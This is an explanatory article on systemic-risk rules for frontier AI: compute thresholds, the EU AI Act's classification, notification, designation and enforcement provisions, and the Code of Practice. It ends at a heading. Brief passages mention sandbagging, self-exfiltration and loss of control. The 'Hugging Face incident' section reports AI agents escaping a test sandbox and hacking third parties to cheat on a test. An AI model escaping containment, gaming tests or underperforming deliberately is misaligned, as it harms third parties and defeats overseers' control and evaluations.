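# Systemic-risk provisions in AI legislation and capability criteria for frontier systems

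## What systemic risk, frontier model and threshold mean in AI law

Systemic-risk provisions in AI legislation place extra duties on the companies behind the most capable AI models, on the ground that these models could cause very large harm. The European Union, South Korea and several US states have enacted such rules. The rules concern general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. Companies covered by the rules typically have to assess their models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. Before imposing these duties, a legislature has to decide which harm the law is about and how a company can tell whether the law applies to it. Many of the terms used to answer both questions come from other fields, and their meanings vary between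 laws.

### Why some rules attach to the model

Most AI rules apply to particular uses of AI. For example, a law may require a bank that scores borrowers with software to check the scores for bias, whichever software it uses. The EU's AI Act classes such sensitive uses as "high-risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the liability of AI developers, distinguishes these rules from rules on systemic risk, which apply before anyone has put a model to a specific use and address abilities of the underlying model that could have widespread effects.

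The case for starting earlier is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use for a regulator to examine, and its abilities can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that finds security holes for a software company can find them for a criminal. Someone could also steal the model before its release, and rules about permitted uses would not help then. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that more capable models attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so any failure does more harm.

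Heim and Koessler would not base most AI regulation on how powerful a model is. Biased hiring calls for rules on hiring software. General-purpose models of any size can infringe copyright and privacy, so rules against this should cover all of them. Only the risk of large-scale harm to society justifies singling out the most powerful models, and that risk also depends heavily on how many people are willing to attack and how well a society's institutions can cope with an attack.

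### Systemic risk, from banks to models

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces its history. In the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of local banks set off further failures across the financial system. Economists formalized the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, and the Lamfalussy Report, a 1990 report by central bankers, brought it into policy. One of the most cited definitions, by Kaufman and Scott, distinguishes the breakdown of "an entire system" from the breakdown of only some component of it. After the 2008 crisis, the legal scholar Schwarcz emphasized the chain reaction in which one event triggers a series of losses that spread from institution to institution.

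In all these versions, the danger comes from connections, so even an ordinary bank can be a systemic risk if enough other banks would fail with it.

AI laws use "systemic risk" more loosely than financial regulation does. The AI Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that companies build on it. As in finance, the harm can spread, but the Act treats the capabilities of a single model as its source.

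Hacker and colleagues regard this as a mistake. If many employers and lenders adopt the same mediocre model, its biases affect all their decisions at once. That is close to what a financial regulator would call systemic, even though no advanced capability is involved. Many AI lawmakers worry instead about a very capable model that helps one group build a biological weapon. Such a model could do enormous harm without any cascade between institutions, so "systemic" here means little more than "very large in scale".

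Similar terms in other laws add to the confusion. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, uses "systemic risk" without defining it and instead lists categories of harm, such as the spread of illegal content. US state laws on advanced AI use the term "catastrophic risk" and define it by the kind of harm and the number of casualties or dollar amount of damage. South Korean law's "high-impact AI" sounds like the EU's "high-impact capabilities" but covers AI used in sensitive fields such as health and credit, regardless of how capable the model is.

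Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of the risk from the choice of models that the law covers, and their proposal applies to all of these laws. A legislature may have good reasons to cover only some of the models that pose a risk. It may want to spare small companies, give everyone a clear cutoff, or spend limited enforcement money where it matters most. None of these reasons implies that the models left out are safe.

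### Frontier models and training compute

Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, written for the think tank Third Way, defines frontier models as the most advanced and capable AI models at a given time. This is adequate as a description, but it does not work as a legal rule because a company cannot tell from it whether its own model qualifies. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that such vagueness leads some companies to overcomply out of caution and others to break the law without knowing it, and that it causes many court disputes about scope.

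Legislatures therefore use thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which an expert group wrote for the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The group concedes that every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because most risks rise continuously, and that thresholds favour quantities people can measure over the risks that worry them.

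The most common quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. This is a total, unlike FLOP per second, which is a speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second performs about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week.

Nobody has to count the operations one by one. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, derive the usual estimate from the way a language model learns. The model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it first makes a prediction, and this forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. A backward pass then works out how to adjust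 the parameters and takes about twice as many operations, so four. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

The formula fits a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is one. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on it, the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

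6 x (405 x 10^9) x (15.6 x 10^12) ≈ 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. The model is therefore above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, where the EU begins to presume high-impact capabilities, and below 10^26, the usual threshold in US law. Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the higher threshold. The Biden administration first used the 10^26 figure in 2023, when no model had crossed it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025.

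A more detailed calculation for the same model, which allows for the extra computation that long texts require, gives Erben and colleagues 4.06 x 10^25 FLOP, some 6 or 7 percent more than the simple formula. They also describe an independent check based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reached. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent of peak, the middle of the usual range, they would take about 67 days to perform 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, which is a normal length for a large training run. Across 23 models with both estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This difference hardly matters for a model several times over the threshold, but for one just under it, the choice of method can decide whether the law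 applies.

How parameters are counted can also move a model across a threshold. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The convention is to count only these active parameters, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows it. By this count, a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, would use 3.6 x 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. A dense model of the same total size, trained on the same data, would use 9 x 10^25.

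The other choice is which stages of training to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, or pre-training. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to the parameters of the released model, including later fine-tuning. They put one such stage for Llama 3.1 405B at only about 1 percent of pre-training computation, but cite an estimate that later training took roughly 20 percent of the whole budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

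### What a law can count

Compute is one of five criteria that a law can use to decide whom it covers. Most of these criteria have parallels outside AI. *The California Report* mentions a US labour law that exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping, the rule that banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important, and the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users.

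| Criterion | When the answer is known | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Tracks capability roughly, and risk more roughly still |
| Capability | During or after training | Hard to measure; developers can game the tests |
| Number of users | After release | Misses theft of the model and any harm before release |
| Company revenue or spending | Usually before training | Revenue reveals little about the model; a fixed sum buys more compute every few years |
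| Designation by an authority | When the authority decides | Companies cannot be sure of the outcome in advance |

The middle column limits what a legislature can ask for. A law cannot sensibly require a company to guard a model during training based on a user count that won't be available until after release. Heim and Koessler rely heavily on this point when they prefer compute as the first criterion, even though they consider capability a better guide to risk. *The California Report* bases the choice of criterion on the law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups should count staff or revenue, and one meant to prevent misuse of a particular ability should test for that ability.

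Laws can also combine criteria. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that covering models that meet a compute threshold *or* a capability test widens the law, because it then includes powerful models trained with less compute. Requiring a compute threshold *and* a minimum training cost narrows the law, and more so as computing gets cheaper. California uses a revenue test differently, to define a class of "large frontier developers" with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

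Three legal devices determine how such criteria work. The first, a rebuttable presumption, is a conclusion the law draws automatically from one fact, such as a compute figure, unless the company shows otherwise. It gives the regulator a quick answer and requires the company, which knows the model best, to prove any exception.

Designation is an authority's decision that the law covers a particular model or company. A regulator can use it to cover a model that falls below every numerical threshold but still looks dangerous.

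In delegated rule-making, a legislature lets another body, such as an agency or the European Commission, fill in or change part of a law without a new statute. For example, the body might change the number in a threshold. In the United States, Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2024) describes this standard as lenient in practice, though some commentators expect the Supreme Court to tighten it.

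### Three jobs for a capability criterion

A capability criterion can do more than decide whom a law covers. Suppose a government agency keeps a test of 100 computer-hacking tasks. A law could use the score in three ways:

- As a scope test: the law covers every developer whose model solves at least 40 of the tasks. A developer whose models all score lower has no duties under it.
- As a duty trigger: a developer that the law already covers, because its model crossed a compute line, must bring in outside testers within 30 days once the model solves 60.
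- As a capability limit: no developer may release a model that solves 90, unless the agency has approved the safeguards.

The test is the same each time, but an error in the score has very different consequences.

A scope test has to determine early and at low cost whether a company is covered, including for the many companies that will turn out to be exempt. Capability scores do neither well. They also create an incentive problem, since a developer outside the law has no duty to let anyone check its results. Heim and Koessler warn that companies could choose convenient tests or design a model to do badly on them while keeping the ability being tested. A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

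A duty trigger avoids much of this, because the law can already oblige the developer to test properly and hand over the results. If the score is wrong, the usual result is an unnecessary or late precaution. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use compute thresholds first, to find the models that deserve a closer look, and then capability thresholds, to determine which protective measures the developer must take. Their general rule is that a crude measure should trigger only light, provisional duties, while a better one can justify heavier duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) likewise treats the compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. On this view, the dispute over whether compute or capability makes the better threshold is largely misconceived, because the two serve different purposes.

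A capability limit needs the most reliable measurement of the three. An error keeps a harmless product off the market or lets a dangerous one onto it, and a developer that wants to release its model must in effect prove that it lacks an ability. This is hard to prove because a low score may mean that the model cannot do the tasks, or only that the testers did not find the right instructions, and small changes in wording can alter the results considerably. Older limits rely on more reliable measurements. US law allows at most 100 parts per million of lead in any part of a toy that a child can reach. *The California Report* offers this as a parallel for deciding which AI developers to regulate, but it is a limit on products, since the law also covers lead-free toys and forbids only those with too much lead. A laboratory can determine a toy's lead content in an afternoon, while no test of hacking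 ability is yet nearly as quick and conclusive.

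## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its Chapter V, which covers general-purpose AI models, has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the chapter through its AI Office. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

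In Chapter V, Articles 51 and 52 determine which models are classified as having systemic risk. Articles 53 and 54 set duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, and Article 56 covers codes of practice.

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the breadth of its abilities and sets no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, supply one. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. That much compute is roughly enough to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The threshold is only indicative. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP does not qualify because it can do little else, while an unusually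 versatile model below the threshold does. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act.

### Capability as the legal test

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text dated 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities must be evaluated with suitable technical tools, such as benchmarks.

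Compute first appears in the next paragraph of the article, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A model trained with 9 x 10^24 FLOP can therefore still be a model with systemic risk, and one trained with 2 x 10^25 FLOP can turn out not to be.

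Article 3(64) requires a model to "match or exceed" the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve. The European Commission confirms that the threshold is not fixed. A model that was among the best in 2024 may fail the test in 2026, even though it could still give an attacker the same help. The definition also does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or in which abilities. Read literally, "match or exceed" might cover only the one or two leading models, but the Commission asks whether a model is among the most advanced, which is a looser test.

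Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to have a significant market impact, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are enough for classification under Article 51, so the provider's duties begin without proof of such an impact. The provider must then identify the risks.

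### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day its model meets the condition, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the main run starts and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations. A company with a lower estimate has to keep monitoring the total. The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent, so a provider could in good faith report 9 x 10^24 for a model that took 1.1 x 10^25.

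Capability is the legal test for systemic risk under Article 51, but the Commission regards only compute figures as triggers for notification. According to a footnote in its guidelines, this applies until it adds benchmarks or other indicators to the article. The current triggers are the 10^25 FLOP threshold and a separate threshold for modified models. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 x 10^24 FLOP that equals the best in the world. Under the wording of Article 51, the model has systemic risk and the provider has the extra duties from that moment, but on the Commission's reading the provider does not have to notify anyone.

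A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. It must show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecast results if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to include details such as the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A company with a model trained with 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP that scores well below the leading models would have a reasonable case, while one with a model trained with 5 x 10^26 FLOP would struggle.

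A provider cannot rebut a model's systemic-risk classification by citing its safeguards. If a model could help someone build a weapon but reliably refuses to, the Commission still classifies it as a model with systemic risk, because someone has to keep checking that the refusals hold. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

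### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model that falls under 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises it. Before doing so it must consider the seven criteria in *Annex XIII*:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the training data
- (c) the amount of training compute
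- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
- (e) benchmark results and other evaluations of capability, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- (f) its reach in the EU market
- (g) the number of registered end-users

The list in Annex XIII has no weights and no minimum score. Its first three items overlap heavily, since the number of parameters and the amount of data largely determine the compute. Under item (c), as reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the Commission can also infer compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training, which is useful when a company has published no figure. Item (e) comes closest to the test in Article 51. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, commissioned studies on Chapter V, and one of them proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities from benchmark scores.

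A provider whose model the Commission designates must comply from the moment it learns of the decision. It can request a reassessment after at least six months, and only if it gives new reasons. If a provider crossed the compute threshold without notifying the Commission, the Commission can also designate its model. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine for failing to notify.

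Items (f) and (g) concern users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular model can easily reach this threshold, but doing so meets only one of the seven criteria and does not by itself bring the model under the extra duties.

In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), another Joint Research Centre study, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues set out how the Commission might use reach. They define it as the number of people who interact directly with a model through a chat interface or an API, the connection that lets other software send requests to the model. They propose that providers above certain thresholds report monthly user counts to the regulator.

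Röttger and colleagues base their argument for counting users on bias. A chatbot that tends to argue against AI regulation, or that gives slightly wrong answers about climate change, has little effect in any one conversation but could shift public opinion over millions of them. This could happen even if the model is not especially capable and nobody misuses it. They do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, so they rate these risks as less severe than those of dangerous capabilities. But they consider the harm almost certain to be happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely catastrophes from dangerous capabilities are.

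Hacker and colleagues find one kind of systemic risk missing from the Act, in which a mediocre model does damage because everyone uses it. It is doubtful that the Act allows the Commission to designate a model for its reach alone. Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to take reach into account as one criterion among others. The annex supports this view, as does Recital 111, which gives significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) restricts systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and a recital cannot override an article. A provider with many users and a middling model would therefore have a good argument in court against designation.

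### The duties in Articles 53 to 56

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

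Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development. They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The European Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents, including the theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's systems.

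These duties are broad, and the Act leaves most of the detail to codes of practice under Article 56. A provider can demonstrate compliance by following a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, and the Commission then mainly checks whether the provider keeps to it. A provider that does not follow a code must demonstrate compliance by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and can expect more requests for information. The existing code calls for providers to define risk tiers for their models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and that Meta has not signed.

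### Who counts as a provider

A company is a provider if it develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the company is located and whether or not it charges for the model. A developer in California whose model runs inside a European company's app is normally the provider. If the developer has clearly ruled out any use in the EU and the European company uses the model anyway, the European company becomes the provider.

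The Act exempts some providers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the documentation duties and from the need for an EU representative. To qualify, the licence must allow anyone to use, change and redistribute the model, and the provider may not make money from access to it. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require a separate agreement from companies with very many users. Exempt providers must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The provider of such an open-weight model must reduce risks throughout the model's life, even though it cannot take back the copies that others have downloaded.

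In principle, the European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, this means about 1.3 x 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that companies will become providers in this way only in exceptional circumstances.

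If a company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In the Llama example, not knowing the original compute would lower the limit to a quarter of its normal value.

The Commission justifies the rule by how much that amount of additional training can change a model. This reasoning makes more sense for capabilities than for safeguards. A company that used a thousandth of the original compute to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests would remain far below the limit, even though it might have changed the risk more than any other modifier. The criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat this company as a provider under the general principle. The Joint Research Centre has published a study proposing that modified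 models be judged by changes in their behaviour instead.

A modifier that becomes a provider only has to document its own changes and training data if the original model had no systemic risk. If the original did have systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55.

### Compute from distillation

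The 10^25 threshold refers to cumulative compute, and Recital 111 includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has written. The European Commission turns this into a fairly detailed list of what to count:

| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
| --- | --- |
| All training that changes the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
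| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of any existing parameters merged into the model | Training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the staff something |
| | Training of the parent model in distillation |

The last item matters most. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "parent" model, and the student often acquires much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a parent with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 x 10^25 FLOP. The parent then generates 5 trillion tokens of private training data. Generation needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token,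 so it takes 4 x 10^24 FLOP. The developer then trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, including the synthetic ones, which takes another 2.4 x 10^24 FLOP.

The student's total is 6.4 x 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold. With the parent's training included, it would be 5.4 x 10^25, over five times the threshold.

A different rule may still cover the student model if the same company made both models. The Commission regards everything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model, so a company's own distilled model could share its parent's classification, although the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to define. If a competitor distils the model from its published answers, this rule does not apply, and the Commission would have to rely on the capability test or designate the student.

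### What has changed since 2024

Article 51 obliges the Commission to adopt delegated acts that adjust the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the technology. The consolidated text of July 2026 still has the original threshold of 10^25. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and put the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to postpone. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April, experts and EU governments were urging an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the following months.

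If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP while the standard for high-impact capabilities rises, more and more models will exceed the threshold without being close to the most advanced. Each of their providers will have to notify the Commission and either accept the extra duties or argue that they should not apply.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly confirmed any designation, successful rebuttal, qualified alert or delegated act under Article 51. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. The European Commission's August statement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) described the Scientific Panel's first meeting as recent, so the panel has had little time to issue alerts.

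The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU adopted in 2026, did not change Articles 51 and 52. Its best-known part delays the rules for high-risk AI systems. For providers of general-purpose models, the main effect is that the AI Office now also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as the developer's own chatbot, and systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. Christoph warned before the adoption that this would stretch the office's already small staff.

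### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties in Chapter V took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalize violations until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a risk and, in the extreme case, to restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the market. A provider can also offer commitments to address a systemic risk, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph compares this procedure to the settlement of EU competition cases.

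The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, since 3 percent would be only €6 million. Christoph estimates that the maximum for Alphabet would exceed €9 billion. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6 percent. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can also be fined for refusing to provide information.

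The AI Office intends to start with technical discussions with providers rather than fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these discussions the Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases in which they are not enough. The Office has also opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a model and want to complain about its provider.

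The AI Office has modest resources for its task. It has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 people in late July. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The 60 members of the Scientific Panel can help with evaluations, but few people are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and many of them work for the companies the Office supervises.

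### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a secure test environment while running as agents, able to carry out long computer tasks on their own. Stan reports that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this to cheat on the test they were taking. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its own models had hacked into three other organizations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

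A general-purpose model did real damage to third parties, the sort of event Chapter V addresses. But the damage occurred during a test, and the Act exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act does not cover such testing.

The Act's wording supports their reading. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The privacy association IAPP explains in its *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* that Article 2(8) excludes such activities from the Act as a whole. If a model in testing is not legally a general-purpose model, it cannot be one with systemic risk, and Article 55 does not apply to it. Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses this phrase for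 planned trials of a system in its intended setting, and nobody at OpenAI had planned a trial on Hugging Face.

On the broader reading, the duties also cover development. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run and expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from then on. Article 55 refers to risks from development. Article 52 is also hard to reconcile with the narrow reading, because it can require a provider to notify the Commission before training has finished, when the model cannot yet be on the market. A defender of the narrow reading could answer that notifying the Commission about a future model is a much smaller duty than managing the risks of every test.

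The exemption no longer applies once the provider places the model on the market after the research, according to Recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024). A company may place a model on the market without selling it. In the Commission's view, internal use counts if the work is essential to a product or service for others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model falls outside the Act because it stays in-house.

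The answer may therefore depend on the model, and only the Court of Justice can settle it. If a company was testing a new version of a model already on the market, the broad reading is better, because the Commission treats all versions from the same training run as a single model. The broad reading is weakest for a model that a company builds, tests and discards without using it for anything else. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, so its status on the day of the escape could matter a good deal.

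Timing may cause a further dispute. Both companies disclosed their incidents before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. In its guidelines, the Commission said it would fine providers who were not fully compliant on that date. To fine either company, it would probably have to argue that the company's risk assessment or security was still inadequate in August, rather than punish the escape itself.

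The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of July, as Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In early September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first known use of the new powers, in which the Commission requested information from several developers it did not name. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but according to Constantin's account of the report, the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people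 use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission favours the broad reading. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

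## The European Code of Practice for models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, offers one detailed method. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Two of its chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it online.

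### Legal standing and signatories

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

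Signing the Code does not protect a company from enforcement. According to the Code's stated objectives, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a provider followed the Code and still violated Article 55. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents.

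In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The first list, in August 2025, had about 26 names, according to Kroet (2025). The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have models with systemic risk, so the safety chapter probably has no practical effect on several of the smaller signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

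Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). TechInformed reported no Chinese companies on the first list of signatories, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were still not listed in September 2026.

Companies that do not sign the Code must still show that they comply with Article 55. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code, so it is a benchmark even for Meta, which did not sign.

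### The four risks and how to find others

Signatories must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes the attack much more harmful. Accidents also count.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them or copies itself.
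- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting security flaws automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories also have to look for further risks. They first list ways their model could threaten public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power and risks to animal welfare. Signatories then decide which of these risks are systemic. Three characteristics are essential and repeat the Act's definition, including that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Six others count towards the decision but are not required, such as how many people use the model, how fast the harm happens and whether anyone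 can reverse it.

The distinction affects how the Code treats the slightly biased chatbot that Röttger and colleagues worry about. The chatbot's reach is only a contributing characteristic, so the signatory can leave the risk off the list if much weaker models have the same bias. This gap in the Code comes from the Act.

### From assessment to report

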